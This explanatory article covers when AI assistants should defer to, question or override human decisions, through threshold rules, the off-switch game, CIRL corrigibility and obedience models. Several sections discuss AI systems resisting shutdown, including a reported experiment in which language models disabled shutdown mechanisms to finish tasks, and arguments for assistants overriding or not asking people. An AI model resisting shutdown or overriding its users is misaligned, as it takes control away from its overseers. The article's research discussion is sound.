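# When AI assistants should override human decisions, and how human bias is modelled in joint decision-making

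## Following, correcting or overriding a choice: the basic problem

Once a person has made a choice, an AI assistant that shares the decision can defer, correct or override. Deferring means carrying out whatever the person chose. Correcting means telling the person that the choice looks mistaken, or proposing another, while they keep the final say. Overriding means carrying out a different option without the person's agreement. Ordinary software, such as spelling correction and driver assistance, already does all three, and decision theorists, behavioural economists and user interface designers have long studied when an override is justified.

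An assistant is meant to serve a person's interests, so overriding a choice helps only if the choice was a mistake by that person's own standards. The assistant cannot observe those standards directly and has to infer them from the choice and perhaps some earlier ones. Every rule for overriding therefore relies on a model of how people choose and how they go wrong, whether or not its designer wrote one down.

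### Forms of authority

An assistant can have more or less power over the outcome. From weakest to strongest, the main forms are:

1. Advise. A grammar checker underlines a phrase and suggests another, and the text stays as it is until the writer accepts.
2. Narrow the options. A streaming service with a child's profile shows a limited set of films, and the child picks from those.
3. Reverse afterwards. Autocorrect waits until the writer has finished a word and then changes it. An attentive writer can change it back.
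4. Intercept and replace. A guide dog stands still when its handler orders it forward into the path of a car, so the order never takes effect.
5. Decide alone. A spam filter sorts incoming mail without putting any choice to the owner.

The examples of the grammar checker, autocorrect and the guide dog come from Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), which argues that cooperative machines should sometimes refuse instructions. Advice is a form of correcting, and reversing and intercepting are both forms of overriding. Narrowing is harder to classify, because the person still makes the final choice from the remaining options, but if the assistant has removed the one they wanted, it has overruled them before they chose.

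Narrowing a person's choices can still work well. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a trained AI agent scores every available action and the person may take only those that score within a set margin of the best. A margin of zero leaves only the agent's top-scoring action, and the widest margin leaves them all. The researchers had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire. Players with the system did about 30% better than players on their own and over 2% better than the agent alone. The agent alone was already far better than unaided players, so most of the 30% gain came from its screening, and the rest came from the players' own choices. Straitouri and colleagues point out that people often know things a system has no access to, such as what a patient told the doctor in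 conversation.

Several researchers have drawn up finer scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort AI agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) distinguishes 20 types of decision authority, including cases where the AI makes the final decision and the human only contributes to it. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, so a highly capable agent can still be required to consult its user before every action. By the same reasoning, an assistant that judges gambles better than its user does not automatically have the right to replace the user's choices. Its designers have to decide when it may, and to do so they need a way to compare the person's choice with the assistant's alternative.

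### What an option is worth

The standard tool for the comparison is expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the person prefers it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(option) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the person should take it.

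Utility is different from money. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that an extra coin matters less to someone who already has many. A rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a poor man might sensibly refuse. A person's risk attitude is how much they like or dislike uncertainty about an outcome, and it is not in itself an error.

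Suppose a person can choose between $35 for certain and a gamble that pays $80 with probability one half and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays $40 on average, but the person takes the $35. Should an assistant switch them to the gamble?

If the person is risk-neutral, so that only the average payoff matters to them, the gamble is worth $40 and the switch gains them $5. If their utility is instead the square root of the money they receive, the gamble's expected utility is ½ × √80 + ½ × √0, or about 4.47. A sure $20 (4.47 squared) would give them the same utility, so $20 is what economists call the gamble's certainty equivalent. In this case the assistant would be swapping $35 for something worth $20 to them, a loss of $15.

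### Why a choice can look wrong

An assistant that expected the person to take the gamble has at least four explanations for the $35.

The person may have slipped. They pressed the wrong button or misread a figure, and would choose differently if asked again. The usual model for this is noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, use it to describe a person giving orders to a robot. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a noise parameter, β:

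P(option) ∝ exp(value of the option / β)

When β is close to zero the person almost always picks the best option, and when β is very large they choose at random. In between, they make a mistake less often the more it would cost them. With a β of $5, the risk-neutral person chooses the gamble about 73% of the time and the $35 about 27% of the time. If the gamble were worth $60 to them, they would take the $35 less than 1% of the time.

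A bias is a different kind of mistake, a systematic departure from what would best serve the person's own preferences. For example, a person might treat an even chance of winning as though it were much smaller. They would take the $35 again tomorrow and give reasons for it. Noisy rationality does not model errors that consistently go in one direction. The best-known model that does is prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities.

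Third, the person may have a preference that the assistant did not expect, such as the square-root utility above. Or they may know something the assistant doesn't, for example that whoever runs the gamble failed to pay out last week.

Slips and biases are mistakes by the person's own standards. Unexpected tastes and private information are not, and overriding a choice based on them does harm. But any of the four can explain the same $35, and a record of choices alone often cannot show which one is responsible. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a self-driving car should yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident, even though the car may receive the same input both times.

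Learning adds a further complication. The odds in the $35 example are known, but often people have to find out what their options pay by trying them. The standard model of this is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The person faces several options, called arms. Each pays out at random from its own distribution, which the person does not know, and on each round they pull one arm and see what it pays. Researchers measure performance by regret, the reward lost over the whole task by not always choosing the best arm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) gives it as

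regret = sum over rounds of (average payoff of the best arm − average payoff of the arm chosen)

Suppose one machine pays 60 cents on average and another pays 40. Someone who pulls the worse machine on 30 rounds out of 100 has a regret of 30 × $0.20 = $6, however lucky they were on those rounds. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022), a study of human behavior in such tasks, treats regret as a common scale for performance on different bandits. Some regret is unavoidable, because nobody can learn which machine is best without trying the others. A pull that looks like a mistake may be a sensible way to gather information, and an assistant that judged each round separately would wrongly block it.

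### A threshold for overriding

With the gains and losses in hand, the rule for overriding takes a few lines. Let q be the assistant's probability that the choice was a mistake, which in the example means that the person is neutral to risk and took the $35 through a slip or a bias. Let G be what an override gains if the choice was a mistake and L what it loses if the choice was right. Let c be the cost of intervening at all, such as the time and annoyance it causes. The assistant should override only if

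q × G > (1 − q) × L + c

Solving for q gives

q > (L + c) / (G + L)

In the example, G is $5 and L is $15. With no other costs, the assistant should override only if it is more than 75% sure that the person is risk-neutral. A cost of $1 raises the threshold to 80%. At a cost of $5, which equals the possible gain, no level of confidence is enough.

In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the same rule for medicine, asking how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. A benefit of 5 and a harm of 15 again give a threshold of 75%.

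The number q must be the assistant's belief after it has seen the choice, because the choice is itself evidence. Suppose that both kinds of person choose with a noise of $5, applied to their certainty equivalents. The risk-neutral person then takes the $35 about 27% of the time, and the person with square-root utility takes it about 95% of the time. If the assistant initially thought the two equally likely, seeing the person take the $35 should lower its probability that they are risk-neutral to 22%. For that probability to stay above 75%, it would have to start above 91%. The real alternatives are also less extreme than these two. If utility is money raised to some power, a power of about 0.84 makes the $35 and the gamble equally good, whereas square-root utility is a power of 0.5. Mild caution is therefore enough to make the sure sum the right choice, although a wrong override then does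 little harm.

The result of the gamble also does not show whether the assistant was right. If the assistant correctly switches a risk-neutral person to the gamble, that person still wins nothing half the time.

### Asking first

An assistant can also ask the user before acting. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It compared the expected utility of opening the calendar, doing nothing and asking. Asking is usually less harmful than acting if the user does not want the service, and slightly worse than acting if the user does. This produces two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one. The thresholds varied with the situation. For example, the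 upper one rose when the user was absorbed in another task, because an unwanted calendar would bother them more. Users could also set the thresholds themselves. Pauker and Kassirer had already added a similar middle range to their medical rule in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Between a lower and an upper threshold, the doctor should order a test before deciding on treatment.

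In the $35 example, suppose a question costs the person $1 worth of time and always gets a true answer. Asking then beats deferring once q passes 20%, and overriding beats asking only above about 93%. Asking is therefore the best option over most of the range where the 75% rule favoured overriding. It works for slips, tastes and private information, since the person can say what they meant or what they know. It helps much less with a bias, because someone who misjudges the odds will misjudge them again when answering. The case for overriding without asking is therefore strongest when the person is biased or there is no time to ask.

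### Weighing gains against losses

The 75% figure is correct only if a dollar gained under one reading of the person counts the same as a dollar lost under the other. Expected utility theory does not justify treating them as equal. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by 100 changes none of their choices, so the theory gives no meaning to comparing one person's utility with another's, and the two readings are in effect two possible people. Subtracting raw square-root utilities from raw dollars would give a threshold of 22%, and multiplying the square roots by 100 first would give 97%. Converting everything to certainty equivalents in dollars avoids this dependence on scale and is a reasonable convention, but there are others. If each reading's scale runs from 0 for winning nothing to 1 for winning $80, the threshold is about 72%.

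Even on a common scale, people may not want gains and losses to count equally. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how much a given patient minds the harm of a treatment because, they note, the basic medical model weighs benefits and harms equally and patients often do not. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) looks at errors that happen only because someone used an AI. In its illustrative example, AI image reading raises the value of a clinic's cancer diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 per patient, but the clinic's own expected utility falls to about 0.15 because cancers missed on account of the AI lead to reviews and lawsuits. An assistant that serves the patient has no reason to count the clinic's costs. But the person may well mind losing $35 through a machine's intervention more than missing out on $5 through their own caution, and the assistant should count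 that. Counting the loss double moves the threshold in the example from 75% to about 86%.

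## When to wait for a person's judgement and when to disobey an order

The threshold rule concerns a choice that the person has already made. Often the assistant has a plan of its own, and must either carry it out at once or propose it to the person and drop it if they refuse. Most of the theory on this question builds on one small game published in 2016. Later papers mostly change one of the game's assumptions to see which results still hold.

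### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal normally has a reason to prevent it, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers, had put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Their game has two players, a person and a robot, which can stand for any AI assistant. The robot has a plan and three options:

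1. Act. It carries out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it.
2. Stop. It abandons the plan, which counts as a utility of 0.
3. Defer. It announces the plan and waits. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off, which again counts as 0.

The robot's only objective is to maximize the person's utility, so their interests never conflict. The person knows what the plan is worth to them, a number U that may be negative, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

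On its own, the robot can do no better than to act if the average of U is positive and stop if it is negative. Deferring brings in the person's judgement. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan worth U. Deferring beats both other options if

average of [π(U) × U] > the larger of (average of U) and 0

A rational person who knows U allows the plan when U is positive and refuses it when U is negative. A robot that defers to such a person therefore gets every good outcome and 0 in place of every bad one. If it acted without asking, it would also get the bad outcomes, and if it stopped, it would lose the good ones. So deferring is never worse than acting or stopping, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that good and bad outcomes are both possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in their first theorem, which holds however confident the robot is.

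Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to someone who always judges rightly is worth 6, because the bad cases drop out. If the person judges rightly only with probability r, a good plan goes ahead with probability r and a bad one with probability 1 − r, so deferring is worth

0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 4

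This is greater than 2 only if r is above 0.6, the robot's probability that the plan is good. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, waiting for the person's judgement is better only if the person is right more often than the robot would be by going ahead. If the robot were 95% sure, the person would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

The figure changes when the loss is larger than the gain. If the bad outcome were −50, acting would be worth −14, so without the person the robot should stop. Deferring would be worth 26r − 20, which is better than stopping only if r is above about 77%. If the person is right 70% of the time, the robot should drop the plan without asking.

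The person's answer helps the robot only because it depends on what the plan is worth. If the off switch were triggered at random, deferring would give the robot some fraction of the plan's average value, and it could always do at least as well by acting or stopping without waiting for the person.

### How much error deferring can survive

When people can make mistakes, whether a robot should defer to them depends on how uncertain it is about the value of its plan. If it knows exactly what the plan is worth, the person can tell it nothing new, and any chance of a wrong answer makes deferring worse than deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

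For cases in between they use noisy rationality, with the person allowing a plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). In the example with +10 and −10, an r of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 25, so the robot should defer to anyone less noisy than that. Their second theorem covers a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. What it gains by deferring is

σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

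The slope is the increase in the probability that the person allows the plan for each extra unit of value, so it measures how well their answers match what is good for them. A correction is an answer that reverses what the robot would have done alone. The second term is the robot's expected loss if corrections were random.

Suppose a person has a β of 5 and the robot values a plan at 2 on average. If the standard deviation of the robot's estimate is 10, deferring gains about 2.1, which roughly doubles the value of the plan. If it is 1, deferring loses about 0.8, even though the person and the robot's best guess are the same.

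Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether more uncertainty always makes an assistant more useful, in a version of the game where the robot also receives a noisy signal of the person's preference. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and help less, and the loss grew with the number of plans it could choose from.

When an assistant is already confident that an action is good, even a small rate of human error can make asking first worse than acting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) imagines an assistant called Rob that may book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right, because there is a 90% chance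 that the booking is good for her, and its average value is then 45. But her answer may mislead Rob, because the line is noisy or because she is not honest, even with herself, about what she wants. If this happens with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. If the range were −40 to 60 instead, booking would be worth 10 and asking would be worth 18 with no errors, and asking would remain better up to an error rate of about 31%.

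Neth distinguishes learning from deferring. According to a well-known theorem in decision theory, free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as exactly analogous. But the theorem covers someone who hears the answer and then decides what to do, whereas an assistant that defers must follow the answer. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

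One reply is that Rob is right to book. If its 90% confidence that she will like the hotel is well founded, a refusal at that 2% error rate has about a 16% chance of being a mistake. She loses 45 on average from a mistaken refusal and only 5 from an unwanted booking, so booking is still the better bet. Neth accepts this if the assistant has a sensible prior (the beliefs it starts with). But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly, since the assistant would always let itself be stopped. Once people can mislead the assistant, whether it lets itself be stopped depends on its prior, and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to write as the preferences themselves. The stakes can also be much higher than a wrongly booked hotel. Neth considers a plan, borrowed from Russell, that halts climate change and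 permanently turns the sky orange, and an assistant confident enough in that plan would have the same reason not to ask.

The theorem also assumes that the assistant maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that real assistants will meet either condition. Exact revision takes too much computation, so an assistant can at best approximate it and has reason to doubt its own updating. Designers may also not want an expected-utility maximiser. An assistant that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, can rationally turn down free information because the information might mislead it.

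### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game the person knows everything that matters. An assistant usually has some knowledge of its own, such as the odds of a gamble or the state of a computer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the person perfectly rational and give each side a private observation. In their main example an assistant has code that will delete some unwanted files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

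| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result over the four combinations of old or new code and version 1.0 or 2.0 is 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person can then infer from a question that the code is new, so they agree on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, and the average rises to 7/4. If the two could share everything they knew, the average would be 2.

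Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can decide alone with no loss. When neither does, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. They extend the example to three versions of the operating system and let the person see either the first digit of the version number or all of it. With only the first digit, the assistant always asks. With the full number, the best joint strategy has it run one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the two exchange short messages beforehand can also reduce how often the assistant defers. More information never makes the result worse as long as both sides play their best joint strategy, but a designer who measures safety by how often an assistant asks may be misled.

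These strategies rely on the person knowing what a question means, and Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works out what happens if they don't. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator on the floor cannot see. The grab is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so they expect the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If the robot asks and the operator takes the question as routine, they will say yes. Each question carries a penalty of 100, so a robot that foresees this answer does not ask, and the stack falls.

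Suppose instead that the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault. Any operator who minds the damage then stops the grab, so asking is worthwhile if the chance that this operator minds is above 100/840, or about 12%. The operator's own estimate of the danger no longer matters, whereas an operator who ignored the meaning of the question would step in only if they already put the chance of a fault above about 34%. Tong suggests keeping questions rare so that they carry information. Over repeated rounds, an operator who at first ignores the questions can still learn what they mean, though some early questions will change nothing.

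### Repeated rounds and the cost of asking

The original off-switch game lasts one round, and the robot can question the person without penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, relaxes both assumptions. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the general framework behind the game, models a person and a robot that share a goal only the person knows. Corrigible systems let people correct them or shut them down. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the robot can take either of two actions, one worth −1 to the person and the other +1. The robot proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. With 99 rounds left, a robot that aims to help has good reason to stay on and propose the second action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", for when the proposal is bad but the robot should stay on. The person then says "shut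 down" only when they want the robot off, so the robot has no reason to resist.

Human error also becomes a bigger problem, because people make more mistakes when judging a long plan with many branches than a single action. This gives the robot more reason to discount their answers. The robot can break its plans into small steps and ask about each one, but then it has to ask constantly. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would ask so often that nobody would want to keep it. The best policy is usually for the robot to ask when it is unsure and otherwise go ahead, which by the strict definition is no longer deferring. Freedman and Gleave think this may still be safe enough, because in their examples a robot that ignored a shutdown command would pause or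 do something cautious, and was unlikely to carry out the plan the person had just refused.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent chooses at every step whether to act or ask a person, and it learns from rewards when each is worthwhile. The off-switch game is the special case with one step and a person who always checks. However, a learned habit of asking depends on the rewards and no longer comes from the agent's doubt about what the person wants.

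### Options the person cannot compare

All these models assume that the person has a definite preference between letting the plan go ahead and stopping it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops that assumption and specifies how the assistant learns the person's preferences. The person first sends a set of comparisons, for example that they prefer a risotto with one amount of butter to a risotto with another. The assistant fits a statistical model to the comparisons and then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or defer to the person.

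The main results of the original game carry over. An assistant that is uncertain about a person's utility should always defer if the person is rational, and an assistant with no uncertainty should never defer to a person who makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulated cases with 30 noisy comparisons each, Benavoli and colleagues had the assistant estimate the person's utility in four ways. Assistants using any of the three methods that tracked uncertainty in the estimate deferred in some cases. The fourth method kept only the best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, and assistants using it never deferred. If deferring also carries a small penalty for communication, an assistant without uncertainty will not defer even to a rational person.

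Next they consider a person who cannot tell two options apart when their values differ by less than some limit. Such a person would accept either, so deferring has a set of possible values, less a small penalty for the vagueness. A cautious assistant defers only if the worst value in the set is at least as good as acting or stopping, and a lenient one defers if the best value is. Under both rules, an assistant that knows the person's utility exactly should never defer when the two options are that close, but one that is unsure may still have reason to.

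*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who have to choose between options they cannot compare. Developers of large language models often show a human rater two answers and ask which is better, without letting the rater say that the answers cannot be compared. One might be kinder and the other more accurate. A rater who is forced to pick may pick differently next time, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that this makes a rational person look like an error-prone one. An assistant that learned from these choices would have less reason to defer to the rater than it should. The remedy is to let people say that they cannot choose and to give the assistant a model of preferences that allows for that reply.

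### Orders, obedience and the gain from disobeying

So far the assistant has proposed and the person has answered, but with an order the person moves first and the assistant then decides whether to carry it out. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this as a game between a human leader and an assistant that follows. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always obeys is less useful and possibly unsafe, but one that refuses may be wrong, in which case its operators should not accept the refusal. Mirsky notes that the assistant must also understand the order before it can sensibly depart from it.

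Milli and colleagues turned this into a problem with measurable quantities. In their model the person gives the robot an order in every round, and the robot carries it out or does something else. Both want the same reward. The reward of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as price or speed, and only the person knows the weights. The person is noisily rational, so their orders are usually good and sometimes mistaken. The robot has to work out the weights from the orders. Milli and colleagues define two measures:

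obedience = probability that the robot does what the person ordered

autonomy advantage = average of (reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action)

The second is the advantage of having a robot that sometimes disobeys. It is zero whenever the robot obeys, so it can be positive only if the robot disobeys some of the time.

Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee by 2 units and orders with a noise of β = 2. They order tea about 73% of the time and coffee by mistake 27% of the time, so a fully obedient robot gives up an average of 0.54 units of the customer's satisfaction per cup. Another robot knows the size of the preference and the noise, but starts out considering either preference equally likely. Each order for tea multiplies the odds that the customer prefers tea by about 2.7, and each order for coffee divides them by the same number. After three orders for tea and then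 one for coffee, the odds that the customer prefers tea are about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%, so the robot should serve tea even though the fourth order was for coffee.

Milli and colleagues prove five theorems about such robots.

The best possible robot acts on the average of the weights it considers possible, given all the orders so far. On average, it never does worse than a fully obedient robot.

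The second result is that, in the long run, any robot whose estimate of the weights settles on the true ones gains the largest possible advantage and obeys only when the order is a best choice. In the example, the robot ends up bringing tea every time, so its obedience falls to 73% and its advantage rises to 0.54. With a noisier customer, the robot eventually gains more, but this takes longer because each order gives less information about what the customer wants.

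According to the third theorem, the best robot always obeys orders if and only if the person is perfectly rational. The first result in the off-switch game is the corresponding claim about letting a person switch the robot off.

The fourth is about the first order, when the robot knows least. Milli and colleagues compare the best robot with a simpler one that ignores prior beliefs and uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed orders most probable. The simpler robot obeys the first order if some set of weights would make that order the best choice, so it obeys whenever any robot that acts on estimated weights would. This requires an upper limit on the size of the weights, since otherwise larger and larger weights would fit a single order better and better. The best robot may disobey such an order, because its prior beliefs can outweigh it.

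An order is called dominated if no set of weights would make it the best choice. Suppose a café sells small, medium and large cups and the robot's model has only one feature, size. Anyone with a positive weight on size should want the large cup, and anyone with a negative weight should want the small one. No customer in the model would want the medium cup, so the robot would never bring it, even when a customer ordered it.

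The fifth theorem covers the case where the robot has the wrong value for the noise, β. The maximum-likelihood robot behaves exactly as it would with the right value, because changing β scales all its estimated weights by the same factor and so leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. A wrong β can change what the best robot does, because that robot also weighs the orders against its prior. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that the customer prefers tea, and the first order is for coffee. If it assumes a β of 2, it still thinks tea is about three times as likely as coffee to be the customer's preference, and it brings tea. If it assumes a β of 0.5, it gives the order much more weight and brings coffee.

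### When the model of the person is wrong

Milli and colleagues then ran simulations with 10 possible actions, 10 features and a noise of 2, drawing the person's weights at random in each run. A maximum-likelihood robot with a correct model did better than an obedient one, and its advantage rose towards the maximum while its obedience declined. The simulated people were noisily rational, as the theorems assume, so the simulations test the theorems but are not evidence about how real people give orders.

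In the next test, the robot had the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the right model, but it still did better than an obedient robot and approached the maximum advantage. When features were missing, it obeyed less often than it should have, and its advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with an obedient robot.

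For example, suppose another customer at the café orders one coffee each morning and three teas later in the day, and never orders by mistake. A robot whose model has no feature for the time of day treats the coffee orders as mistakes and brings tea every morning. It is wrong every time it disobeys, and it becomes more confident as it sees more orders. If the model instead had an irrelevant feature, such as the weather, the robot would only need more orders to rule that feature out, and it would obey the customer more often in the meantime. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

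Designers cannot list everything a person might care about, so Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features, based on the fourth theorem. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, and for each one it works out what it would have done if that order had been the only one it had ever received. If the list of features is good, it should nearly always find that it would have obeyed, since orders that no weights can explain should be rare. If it would often have disobeyed, the list is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate.

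With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test is fairly insensitive to human error, because a mistaken order is usually one that somebody with other tastes could sensibly have given, so it passes. Requests for medium cups would fail the test and keep the robot obedient. But the test checks each order separately. The customer who wants coffee in the morning would pass, because orders for coffee and tea each make sense alone, and the robot would start bringing the wrong drink after the trial.

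### Which results need a correct model

The first and third theorems assume that the robot's prior, features and noise model are all correct. The second requires an estimate that converges to the true weights, which is impossible if the features are incomplete. The fifth still holds if the robot has the wrong noise level, but it assumes that worse errors are rarer. A biased person repeatedly gives the same kind of wrong order, and a robot with this model will mistake the bias for a preference, because choices alone do little to distinguish the two. The model also assumes fixed preferences, so it does not describe someone who is still finding out what they like.

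In the off-switch game, a wrong prior or a wrong model of the person can also remove the system's reason to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), by Carey, expects the first version of an advanced AI system to contain errors and argues that the system should accept correction in spite of them. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an assistant convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. The assistant will not change its mind when the user asks for chocolate, and it may decide that the user has a bias against admitting to plain tastes. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of Carey's work, describes the alternative that Carey prefers, in which a system should obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified part of it works, even if its beliefs about human preferences are wrong.

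Two of the 2025 papers formalise this. An assistant that weighs obedience against its task on one scale will disobey if the task is valuable enough. With a penalty of 50 for ignoring a shutdown command, for example, it will ignore the command whenever finishing the job is worth more than 50. The second paper by Benavoli and colleagues therefore ranks obedience above the task. The assistant first compares its options on whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and it considers the task only to choose among those that do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses five ranked objectives, with deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and low impact all ahead of the reward for the task. Its proofs cover tasks with many steps and limit the probability of a safety violation even when the system has learned each objective imperfectly.

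Benavoli and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and others, who warned language models that they would be shut down when they began their next task. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow the shutdown when it was in the system prompt, whose instructions are supposed to take priority, than when it was in the user's message.

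An assistant that ranks deference first avoids the dangers of disobedience but also loses its benefits. A car that followed this ranking would obey a toddler's order to stop. The ranking suits shutdown commands because stopping is usually safe. But the assistant has no safe default when someone chooses a sure $35 over a gamble worth $40 on average. If it defers, the person forgoes the gamble, and if it overrides them, they lose the sure $35. To tell which would be the mistake, the assistant needs a model of how people value gambles.

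## How people's choices between known gambles are modelled

The choice between the $35 and the even chance of $80 has known odds, because the person can see every payoff and its probability. Economists and psychologists have asked people to make many thousands of such choices and built models from the answers. A good model lets an assistant predict what someone will choose. To justify an override, the assistant also has to decide which parts of the model describe what the person wants and which describe their mistakes.

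### Curved utility

The classical explanation of risk aversion is Bernoulli's observation that each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. The usual formula has one parameter, r:

U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

When r is 1, utility is the logarithm of x instead. Someone with an r of 0 is neutral to risk, and a higher r means more caution. The square-root utility in the earlier example corresponds to an r of 0.5. Economists call this form of utility constant relative risk aversion, because multiplying every prize by a number multiplies the certainty equivalent by the same number. A person with an r of 0.5 values a 50% chance of $80 at $20 and a 50% chance of $80,000 at $20,000.

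The difficulty is deciding what x stands for. In the standard theory, it is the person's total wealth, including any prize. For someone with $50,000 and an r of 0.5, the gamble is worth $39.99, so they should choose it over the $35. They would need an r above 300 to prefer the $35, and anyone that cautious would refuse an even chance of losing $110 or winning any sum, however large. The economist Matthew Rabin generalised this argument in 2000. Because curvature over total wealth cannot explain caution about small sums, researchers who fit the formula to experiments usually let x be the prize alone.

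### Choices that no utility curve fits

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that cause trouble for a utility function of any shape. In a common version, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and go for the $5 million in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, their first choice means that

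U($1 million) > 0.89 × U($1 million) + 0.10 × U($5 million)

or, after subtracting the 0.89 from both sides, 0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million). Their second choice means exactly the opposite.

These choices violate the independence assumption, under which swapping an outcome that two options share with the same probability for another in both options should not change which one a person prefers. Both of Allais's first options include an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing it with nothing produces the second pair. Economists call the reversal the common-consequence effect.

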